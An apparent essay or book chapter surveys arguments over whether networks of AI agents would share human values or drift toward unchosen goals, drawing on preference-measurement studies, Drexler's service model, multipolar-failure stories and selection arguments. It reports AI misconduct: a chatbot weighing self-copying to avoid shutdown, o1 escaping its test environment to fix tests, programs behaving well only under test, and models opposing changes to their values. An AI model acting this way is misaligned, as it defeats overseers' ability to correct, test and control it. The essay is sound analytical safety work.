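A network could share human values without containing any people if it had learned those values from them. Language models learn by predicting vast amounts of human text, and they can't do that well without representing what people admire, fear and forgive. Goertzel made a similar point about the Web mind, whose memory would be the pages that people had written. Such a system starts with concepts such as fairness and cruelty, which Omohundro's chess robot never had. But human text also records bigotry, revenge and ambition, so a system that learned from it accurately might not have the values that people would choose to pass on.

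In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what models prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or Japan granting citizenship to some AIs. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and presented every pair in both orders because an indifferent model will often keep answering "A" whichever outcome comes first.

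To turn the choices into a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, they treated the utility of an outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 1/2, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the means and variances to some of the choices and used them to predict others. Good predictions mean that the choices are coherent, in the sense that they fit a single ranking. Circular preferences, like those of the agent driving between Memphis, New York and Chicago, fit none.

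Larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options were ranked in a circle. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The models' preferences also became more alike as they grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that overlapping training data was the cause, which is roughly what the inheritance argument predicts.

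Hardly anyone would have chosen some of the preferences. To compare lives, the researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people from each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life had about the same utility as ten American lives, and one atheist's life about the same as ten Christian lives. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Because a logarithm grows slowly, a modest difference in b produces a large ratio of lives. If two countries have the same a, a difference of only 2.3a produces a ratio of ten. The exact ratios are therefore less reliable than the direction of the preference.

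Other results were mixed. Larger models were more averse to coercive power, which requires physical force, but also more opposed to futures in which their own values had changed. In a first attempt to correct such preferences, the researchers trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so people can change such preferences, at least while they are still doing the training.

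A direct comparison with people supports the same conclusion as the exchange rates. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measures how far the value profiles of leading models lie from the human average. Closed models were 86.7% farther from that average than two humans are from each other on average, and open models were 42.7% farther. Most of the models were closest to a human type that scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. The values they have inherited are recognisably human but lie at the edge of the human range.

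### Whether the preferences are goals

These findings would matter less if the preferences were an artefact of the questions. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) point out that a utility function can be fitted to almost any fixed set of choices, and that a harder test is whether it extends to new cases. They took 100 of the original statements and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. For example, a statement about a government easing censorship might have versions ranging from a token gesture to complete freedom of the press. They had models choose between every version and the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

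Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed. The models could distinguish the better version, picking it 97.3% of the time when shown two side by side. Larger size did not bring the improvement that Mazeika and colleagues had found. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini passed 74.3%.

The test is strict about dips, since even a fall from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, although most sequences generally trended upwards. It is lenient about sequences that never move, which pass, and Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, produced notably flat curves. The results by subject are more informative than the overall score. Models were most consistent about life and the survival of species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing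 disagreements in the text they learned from. If so, better learning won't rescue the inheritance argument, because on many subjects there is no single set of human values to inherit.

The setting also affects a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had found GPT-4o's preferences stable across seven languages and even in the middle of long software logs. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models rank countries differently in different deployment contexts. A network would run copies of the same model in thousands of contexts, so its parts might not share even the values they started with.

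A system can also rank outcomes without steering towards any of them, so a preference is not necessarily a goal. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the connection by asking seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was the best, and chose outcomes that the model had ranked either high or low. The models' rankings were highly coherent, yet judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work written for high-ranked outcomes only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%, so they had room to do better.

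This is good evidence against inferring a motive from every ranking, but it doesn't show that models' values have no effect on their behavior. In the same experiment, models did worse work when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but did not reliably predict how well they performed. *Value Leakage* (2026) finds that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who receives it. Persisting in a task is closer to steering toward an outcome than writing a polished essay is. On present evidence, what models inherit from human writing affects what they will help with and how long they keep going, but it falls well short of a settled set of human goals.

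### Moral truth and motivation

The remaining argument, which Bostrom doubted, is that a sufficiently intelligent network might become good by thinking, even if it had learned nothing from people.

Whether greater intelligence would lead the network to share human values depends on whether reason can shape an agent's goals. The philosopher David Chalmers contrasted two views of this in a 2010 paper on the singularity. On a view that goes back to David Hume, reason helps an agent achieve its goals but does not set them, so greater intelligence would not change its values. On a view associated with Immanuel Kant, some moral requirements bind every rational being, and a more rational agent would be more moral. The orthogonality thesis fits with Hume's view. If Kant was right, people might have less need to choose the network's values and more reason to make sure that it reasoned well.

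Steve Petersen defends a more modest version in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), written in reply to Bostrom. He argues that a complex goal is hard to write down in advance, so a machine with such a goal would have to learn what it was. To do that, the machine would have to reason about its own aims and try to make them fit together. It would already need to reconcile its present aims with those of its future self, and a superintelligence would recognize that no sharp line separates this from reconciling its aims with those of other agents. Reasoning that takes everyone's goals into account begins to resemble ethics.

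The argument is more plausible for a network than for a single machine, because a network may be the "functional soup" that Bostrom described, with no clear lines between one agent and the next. But the line between the network and the people outside it may still be quite sharp. An agent can also understand someone's goals perfectly without adopting them. A good poker player, for example, knows what the other players want and uses that knowledge to win their money. Petersen offers the conclusion only as a possibility, and it doesn't cover a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify outright.

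The usual reply to moral convergence is that knowing what is right need not motivate anyone to do it. A man who cheats an elderly relative may agree that it is wrong, explain clearly why, and do it anyway. Kantians answer that he is irrational to that extent. They may be right, but this kind of irrationality doesn't stop him from planning the fraud competently, and competent planning is what makes a network hard to control.

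Even a network that found the moral truth and followed it might not share human values. It might conclude that animals count for as much as people, or that its own trillion agents do. People who think morality has improved over the centuries should expect a much better moral reasoner to find fault with them, and they might dislike how it acted on that judgment.

Measurements of language models give the argument little support. Models agree with one another more as they become more capable, which would be expected if they were all approaching the truth, but also if they were trained on much the same text. Their views on American politics also cluster together, and few people on any side would regard those views as moral truths.

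## The view that there would be no single mind with goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) rejects the assumption that a network would have values of its own, which underlies both the fear that it would resist people and the hope that it would share their values. He expects superhuman ability to arrive as a large collection of AI services, such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design, each of which does a limited job for a client. Together they could do anything a single superintelligent machine could, because one of them would build new services. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services", and it resembles what later writers call patchwork AGI.

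Good imagined the intelligence explosion as one machine designing a better one. Drexler divides the same work into separate jobs, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and points out that none of them requires skill at everything else. As developers automate more of these jobs, an improvement in one speeds up the others. Progress could then accelerate as Good expected without any program rewriting itself. The network as a whole would still modify itself, because some parts would keep building replacements for others.

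Self-driving cars already improve in roughly this way. If a million cars drive a thousand miles each, together they produce a billion miles of experience. The manufacturer can collect the data, train a new version of the software, test it and send it to every car. Between updates, the software in the cars stays fixed. A car that learned only from its own trips could not improve as fast, so Drexler sees little to gain from building agents that change themselves while in use.

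Such services would also have little reason to resist shutdown, since a translation program has no task left once it has returned its text. Drexler draws on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that if great intelligence can serve almost any goal, it can serve a small one that ends within an hour. He also wants developers to penalise systems for using computing power and causing side effects, so that better optimisation makes a system do less outside its task. This penalty would give Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip machine a reason to stop recounting its paperclips.

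### A chip designer and a chip tester

In Drexler's outline of an automated design office, the aims would come from people. Suppose an engineer wants a hearing-aid chip that uses less power. One service turns her request into a technical specification, asking about anything she left out, such as the highest acceptable price. A design service generates thousands of candidate layouts. A testing service simulates them and scores them against the specification, and the design service uses the scores to produce a better batch. Eventually the engineer chooses between two finalists, one that runs for 30 hours and costs $4 and another that runs for 40 hours and costs $7, and her company decides whether to manufacture the one she chose. A separate development service uses reports from hearing aids in use to build the next version of the design service.

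People set the aims when they make the request, approve the specification, choose a finalist and release the product. The design service could be far better at its work than any human engineer without deciding which chips the company should make. The testing service is also a check on the design service. The company can buy the tester from a rival supplier, train it to find faults and let it see only the layouts. Drexler thinks that collusion would be hard between systems with opposed jobs, and that a fixed program can't negotiate at all.

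If the chips are for training AI, better chips lead to better design services, and the cycle could become very fast. Drexler argues that people could monitor this basic research from outside without slowing it down. They would need to be closely involved only in developing products that affect the world, where developers have to find out what people want anyway.

The design service might still influence the engineer's choice by exaggerating the merits of one layout. Drexler's remedy is for developers to reward advice for how good the results would be if the engineer accepted it. Manipulating her would then gain the service nothing, because the reward wouldn't depend on how likely she is to accept. If developers instead rewarded advice for the results it brings about, the service would gain by getting its advice accepted, through manipulation if necessary. Drexler admits that developers competing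 for customers may reward appealing advice anyway.

### Intelligence and the drive to survive

Another argument against a power-seeking network is that intelligence brings no desire to survive or dominate. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article. They argue that animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured those instincts. Intelligence helped some animals survive, as horns did, but neither creates an urge to rule. The article's example is female Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance. AI systems did not evolve under these pressures, so LeCun and Zador conclude that the systems' intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

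This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a network would want power simply because it was clever. It doesn't answer Omohundro, whose chess robot has no survival instinct but still resists being unplugged. LeCun's claim that intelligence doesn't supply goals is close to the orthogonality thesis, from which Bostrom drew much more worrying conclusions.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines an experiment that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took as a sign that chatbots want to survive. Researchers told a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email saying that its owners had dropped that goal and were shutting it down, and explaining how it could copy itself to a new server. When asked whether Anthropic's model Claude has a survival instinct, Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent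 agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. Omohundro makes the same argument. But the researchers gave the chatbot its overriding goal, so the experiment is poor evidence that a model would have such a goal without being given one.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, contrasts the lasting drives of animals with the narrow, temporary targets of software, and observes that a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. This is true of a model on its own, but anyone can write a standing instruction, and a simple program can keep prompting the model to carry it out. A commenter on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* who takes the danger seriously agrees that language models seem to lack preferences that stay coherent over time, unless a prompt or the surrounding software tries to give them some.

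Drexler largely accepts the warning for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay, he agrees that instrumental convergence would apply to such systems, but he denies that high ability requires such goals. The disagreement is therefore partly about what people will choose to build, which facts about intelligence cannot settle.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

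A system with a lasting goal would also have to pursue it steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by repeatedly doing the same wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They divided errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Total error is made up of bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which is the inconsistent part. Incoherence is defined as variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is.

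If someone weighs 70 kg and their bathroom scales always show 73, the squared error is 9, all of it from bias, so incoherence is 0. If the scales alternate between 67 and 73, their average is correct but the variance is 9, so incoherence is 1. If they alternate between 70 and 72, bias² and variance are both 1, so the error is 2 and incoherence is 1/2. The error is lower in the third case than in the first, but incoherence is higher, so a system can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time.

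For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of this formula based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right answer, and variance measures how widely its individual answers spread around that average.

They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included answering questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and repairing real software faults. For each attempted repair, they recorded which of the software's tests passed.

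Incoherence rose with the length of reasoning, or the number of actions, in every setting. Questions that need more reasoning are also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern. Length may not be the cause either, since uncertainty between answers might make a model reason for longer. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* also argues that the main experiment on length doesn't settle whether the paper's conclusion is true.

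The effect of scale was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The researchers also gave small models an artificial task, training them to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. In a survey, one group judged the intelligence of people, animals, organisations and AI models, and another group judged their incoherence. Those judged more intelligent were also judged more incoherent, but this is evidence only about people's opinions.

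Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, the failures would probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique by the LessWrong writer RobertM, objects that coherence stayed level or rose with model size in most of the experiments. A commenter on that critique, who appears to be one of the researchers, agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially the alignment of superintelligence. Another commenter complained that the share of error due to variance has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A burglar who tries a different window every night is unpredictable, but his goal stays the same. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding on length but argues that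 the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The choice of tasks is a more serious limit. Each task that measured bias had a known target, and Hägele and colleagues believed that the training objectives for these tasks matched what people wanted. They warned that if developers reward the wrong thing, that mistake could cause most of the errors in more capable models as other sources of error shrink. The study therefore gives little reassurance about badly chosen rewards. The research was also done in the summer of 2025, and later models can carry out much longer tasks.

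A network might also cancel out much of its parts' inconsistency. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Suppose one answer has a bias² of 1 and a variance of 9, so its incoherence is 0.9. Averaging 81 independent answers cuts the variance to 1/9 and the incoherence to 0.1. A network with many copies of a model could therefore make their shared mistakes very consistently. Averaging works less well for actions, because a system usually can't undo one action in the world and try another.

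A system that becomes less coherent also may not become less dangerous. *Notes on the "hot mess" theory of AI misalignment* reports that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, had earlier suggested that a system's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By this measure, a system with an ability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effective ability of 50, while one with an ability of 1,000 that applies only a fifth coherently has an effective ability of 200.

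### Why people turn tools into agents

The economic objection to Drexler's view is that customers want finished jobs, so companies will combine services into agents that finish them. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but a tool, such as Google Maps, displays the answer, while an agent carries out the action. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern replies that people want to reach their destination rather than get good directions.

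The need for speed also puts pressure on companies to remove people from decisions. If a person accounts for half the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the rate of decisions, so going any faster requires removing the person. Removing people may eventually improve the quality of decisions too. In chess games between teams of people and computers, the human players at first improved the computers' play, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

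Drexler had conceded part of this, since he expected people to hand over fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. But he expected them to keep strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. Gwern answers that people who rely on good advice stop checking it and lose the skill to do so. The hearing-aid engineer has real control if she compares two chips in an afternoon, but if she has to approve two hundred designs in a morning, the services are in effect choosing for her.

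Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its actions can choose what to learn from. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will improve faster if it can choose to train on more photographs of cats. The point is sound, but choosing training data is a limited job that doesn't require a goal in the outside world, and Drexler would give it to a development service.

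Even a system that only gives advice may lead people to give it more power. *Tools want to become agents* notes that the best plan for achieving a goal uses all the available resources well, and the AI itself may be the most powerful of them. A hospital that asks for the best way to cut its waiting lists may get a plan that puts the system in charge of bookings. Advice can also have large effects even if the system is given no more power. When thousands of drivers follow the same directions, they alter the traffic, and Gwern describes them as becoming appendages of the supposed tool.

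Deployment since 2025 has mostly gone the way Gwern expected. AI companies now sell agents that write software, search the web and operate other programs with little supervision. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes this to demand from users. It also describes how OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Limiting a system's task therefore doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will be limited, since even a task that takes minutes can give it a reason to get around an obstacle.

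Specialisation has gone less far than many of Drexler's readers expected. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that his report neglected foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many jobs. Drexler had compared a specialised system to a racing car, which can't carry a load of passengers, but a foundation model working as a chip designer keeps many abilities the job doesn't need. If the testing service runs on the same model, it may miss the same faults as the chip designer.

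### Many agents without a common goal

Drexler's description of how people combine AI systems has held up better than his forecast that they would have little reason to build general agents. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, his retrospective on the report, still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. It argues that most "agentic" products organise work on particular tasks, with some models proposing plans, others criticising them and others carrying out the steps. This seems a fair description of much of what companies sell. Even an agent that spends a week repairing a program is working on a task that ends.

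Some customers will want agents whose work never ends. Anyone who wants a larger income, for example, has a reason to buy a system that maximises money, which Drexler himself named as an especially difficult case. He may be right that nothing about the technology requires a long-term goal, but his claim is a poor prediction of what people will ask for.

Gwern's argument, however, implies many agents and gives no reason to expect them to share a goal. A shop's purchasing agent will try to get a low price from a supplier's sales agent, which will try to get a high one, and the network needn't favour either. The spread of agents therefore weakens Drexler's claim that there would be no single mind less than it weakens his claim about goals. The claim could still be wrong, since he warned that linked services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, which is why formal tests for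 a collective agent matter. A simpler danger is that one owner's agents come to run most of the services. The network could then have a single goal, whether the owner chose it or trained it into the agents by mistake.

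## The view that it would drift to goals nobody chose

Many agents with separate goals can together produce an outcome that none of them wants. A fishing crew that holds back makes almost no difference to the stock, so every crew has a reason to catch all it can. Together the crews may wipe out the stock, although each would rather have fish next year. Some writers expect a self-modifying network to go wrong in the same way. People and programs would make many small changes, each sensible to whoever made it, until the network as a whole tended to produce outcomes that no person or program had chosen. This could happen without any machine rebelling, and even if Drexler is right that there will be no single mind.

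### Schneider's global brain

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, uses Heylighen's term "global brain" but does not share his optimism. She argues that AI systems will keep improving until at least one has an integrated, worldwide presence on the internet and works with the leading apps and search engines. In her view, people will become part of it by exchanging information with it, which they can do with a phone and without brain implants. Someone scrolling through social media supplies data to a program that changes what they see next, which affects what they do.

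Schneider classes the global brain as a complex adaptive system, one whose many parts adapt to one another without a central controller directing them all. Economies and flocks of birds are examples. Such systems show weak emergence, in which the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of the parts but is unexpected given the rules the parts follow. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. None of the drivers planned this, though someone who knew enough about each driver could work it out in principle.

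Schneider then distinguishes two kinds of global brain. A "leashed in" one is under an organisation's control, while an autonomous one makes its own decisions, sets goals and acts on them, perhaps in ways the owners of its parts can neither predict nor understand. A leashed global brain may become autonomous over time, and the two kinds can overlap if an organisation controls most of a system while some parts act on their own. Schneider thinks even a leashed global brain would be dangerous in the wrong hands, since an authoritarian state could use it to watch everyone.

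The step from unexpected behaviour to goals is the weakest part of Schneider's argument. A traffic jam has no goal, and a market can settle on a price that nobody set without having one either. Schneider allows that engineers might give a global brain the ability to choose its own goals, or that the ability might evolve, but she says little about how it would evolve.

Schneider is more persuasive about control. She and Kyle Kilian developed the idea of a "megasystem control problem", in which rival organisations design AI services separately, the services interact, and nobody has authority over the combination. This differs from the usual worry that one machine will become clever enough to outwit its makers. For example, an airline's pricing program might react to a travel company's booking assistant, which then buys and cancels hundreds of tickets, leading a bank's fraud detector to freeze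 the customers' cards. Each program does what its owner wanted, but none of the three firms can change the other two's software. A company can test and correct its own chatbot, but Schneider compares this to studying a single bird to explain a flock.

As evidence that such interactions produce new behaviour, she cites an OpenAI simulation of hide-and-seek in which competing teams of AI agents began hoarding objects to gain an advantage. The simulation shows that competition can produce strategies nobody programmed, but its world was small and closed. Experiments on groups of language-model agents test the point more directly.

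People may also be unable to tell where such a system begins and ends. Several networks can share one app and use its data for different purposes, and governments may secretly run systems that draw on the public ones. A regulator who can't list a system's parts will struggle to test it or order its shutdown. But the same difficulty weakens Schneider's case, because specialists who can't identify the system can't check whether it has goals. She thinks a global brain either exists already or will probably exist within five to ten years, and admits that hidden capacities make it hard to know which.

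Governments influence systems they can't fully describe. A central bank doesn't know what each household will buy, but it can usually reduce borrowing by raising interest rates, because most borrowers respond to them. People might likewise be able to control a network by changing something that most of its parts respond to, such as the price of computing power. Schneider's problem would then be serious mainly if no such method existed, or if it stopped working as the network changed itself.

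### Processes that continue whoever runs them

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) offers the mechanism that Schneider's account lacks. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people lead at different times. The process is robust because distracting one member doesn't stop it, and "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't depend on who does which job. It may be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing hers alone.

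Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Software companies sell an assistant that recommends profitable decisions to managers and soon does most of the managers' work. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction and utilities, negotiate faster and increasingly trade with one another, until together they need nothing from firms outside the web. They dismiss their workers with generous payments and sell goods very cheaply, so nobody can easily prove in court that they have done harm. Each firm roughly aims to maximise production, but its real objective is encoded in trained numbers that nobody can interpret. By the time people agree that the firms are working against them, everyone depends on the firms' well-defended facilities. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

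Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the firms, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. The ending stays the same because competition keeps correcting departures from the path. If one firm slows down to keep people involved, a faster firm takes its business. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, explained that in such cases the structure of the market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, is a better guide to the outcome than the choices of particular firms. Aligning or closing one company's system would achieve little, since another company would fill the gap.

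Critch wrote every version, so the repeated ending is not itself evidence. One reviewer admired the essay but was unconvinced by its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may refuse to deal with machines.

The speed of the process also depends on how much it costs to look after people. Suppose that most owners reinvest 99% of their returns, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. At the same rate of return, by the time the others' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, hers has grown about 6,900-fold. Her wealth relative to theirs has fallen by a little under a third, but she has not been driven out of business. For Critch's story to work, looking after people would have to cost much more, or the firms that ignore people would need some other advantage.

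Owners and governments could also agree to stop. A few countries account for most of the world's economic output and can regulate the companies within their borders. Their leaders have avoided nuclear war so far, and they would have just as strong a reason to avoid extinction by automated companies. Honest and competent AI advisers would warn them in time. The extinction ending therefore seems to require many individual systems to be misaligned or bad at forecasting, so their alignment matters more than the story suggests.

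This is a good answer to a visible, imminent disaster, but a weaker one to a gradual loss of control in which each step brings real benefits and no single step looks like the one to refuse. For example, a government that relaxes a reporting rule to attract a factory gets jobs and tax revenue immediately, while the loss of oversight may not matter for years.

"Goal" may be the wrong word for what happens in these stories. Critch advises against treating the processes as agents, and notes that some of them are beneficial, such as the routines that keep high-reliability organisations working safely. The production web does adjust to obstacles, since firms that can't automate one job will automate another. But a river also flows round a boulder without having a goal, so such adjustment may not be enough to make the whole network an agent.

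A process without goals won't plan against a new tax or law, so people may be able to redirect the drift without a struggle. But the companies inside the process do plan ahead, and they can lobby against the tax or law.

### Selection among programs

Competition can change the programs in a network as well as the companies that run them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that evolution by natural selection can happen without genes, because it needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out. The members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new versions from old ones, and users prefer some to others. Web browsers evolved in this sense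 when users left Internet Explorer for Chrome and Microsoft based its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

A small advantage is enough to transform a population. Suppose that 1% of the programs in a network are of a variant that grows 10% faster than the rest in each cycle of copying and replacement. If its starting share is p and its growth relative to the others is r, its share after n cycles is

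pₙ = prⁿ / (prⁿ + 1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and r = 1.1, the variant's share reaches one half when 1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.2. The variant becomes the majority in the 49th cycle and passes 99% in the 97th. If the network replaces its programs weekly, the variant becomes the majority in less than a year. With an advantage of only 1%, it would take 462 cycles, or almost nine years.

For much of that time there is little to notice. After 24 cycles, about half the time it needs to become the majority, the variant still has only 9% of the network. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to show that the logic isn't confined to biology, explains why. If copies are exact, it is

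Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is a trait, w is the number of copies a program leaves, and a bar marks an average. No term in the equation represents anyone's intentions. Let z be 1 for the variant and 0 for everything else, so its average is the variant's share, p. The covariance is then 0.1 × p(1 − p), which is tiny when the variant is rare and largest when it makes up half the population. The share rises by about 0.1 percentage points in the first cycle, but by 2.4 points in the cycle after it reaches one half.

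The calculation works for any trait that helps a program spread, including accuracy, which people want. Hendrycks worries about traits people don't want. For example, one company might tell its agents never to break the law, while another tells its agents not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents can do everything the first's can and a few things more, so they will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy them.

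Selection can also make a network hard to switch off. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so tied to daily operations that stopping it would be inconvenient. People are more likely to deactivate the first, so more systems like the second remain. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, neither system has to work out that staying on is useful. The selection argument therefore adds to the case for instrumental convergence, because it doesn't depend on agents that plan far ahead or have lasting goals. Hendrycks calls the resulting programs "selfish", meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whatever they intend.

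Giving every agent a good goal might not prevent this, because agents pass parts of their work to other agents that have their own goals. In 2010, two agencies of the US government worked against each other when the Department of Agriculture ran a campaign encouraging Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat.

Boudry doubts that intelligence brings a desire to survive, but in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he accepts that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and works as well in computers as in living things. In *The Selfish Machine?*, he and the philosopher Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks that selection need not favour selfishness. Their best example is dogs. An article on Human Progress explains that dogs have evolved under human selection for thousands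 of years, and that most breeds are friendly because breeders don't let dogs that attack people reproduce. Boudry says in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

The arithmetic partly supports this reply. If inspectors delete a tenth of the variant's copies in every cycle, its relative growth falls to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and it slowly disappears. They don't have to find every copy, because removing slightly more than 9% in each cycle is enough to make the variant decline.

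However, they have to recognise the variant. A breeder can see that a dog bites, but a program may behave well only while someone is testing it. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which contained software that reduced their emissions during official tests. If inspectors delete only the programs that fail a test, they select for programs that pass it, including any that would misbehave outside it.

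Breeders must also want the right traits. Human Progress notes that people have bred some dogs for aggression towards other animals, and a company may prefer an assistant that keeps users talking over one that helps them quickly. Domestication protects the public only if the people who choose the programs share the public's interests or are accountable to it. A network that designs its own successors largely controls its own reproduction, unless people keep a veto over which successors run. The dog example is much more reassuring about present AI products than about a self-modifying network.

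Schneider argues that a global brain would not evolve by a Darwinian process, because market forces, computing costs and regulation would determine how it changed. She and Hendrycks disagree mostly about the word "Darwinian". He counts market forces as a kind of selection, and accepts that regulation and cooperation could weaken it. He is certain that selection would occur but considers its strength an open question, which seems right. Its strength depends on how much programs vary, how quickly they change and how fiercely their owners compete.

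### Institutions that no longer need people

People select AI systems mostly as customers, employees, voters and officials, and they could lose influence in all of these roles. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because they can't work without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every known society.

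Kulveit and colleagues report that payments for labour in the United States had stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and that consumer spending was around 70%. People can buy coffee largely because they earn money by doing work that others need. If AI systems did the work, much of this money would go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. The early signs might be misleading, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while automation leaves some tasks to people, then collapse before automation is complete.

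States need people to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers might be in the same position. It might also automate its security forces, and its citizens would then lose the protection of having soldiers and police officers who can refuse an order.

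They make a similar argument about culture. Ideas that badly harm the communities that hold them have tended to die out because those communities lose to others. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them to one another, an idea could keep spreading even after it has ruined the people who believed it.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer need them for revenue. Even if every AI system did what its owner asked, people might still grow richer for a long time while losing influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems could use these more profitably.

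Markets and states already produce outcomes that nobody wants, yet people partly govern them. For example, tobacco companies spent decades influencing politicians and public opinion, but many governments still restricted smoking. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that those governments needed their citizens. That is a fair answer, because past reforms can't show that reform would work once people were no longer needed.

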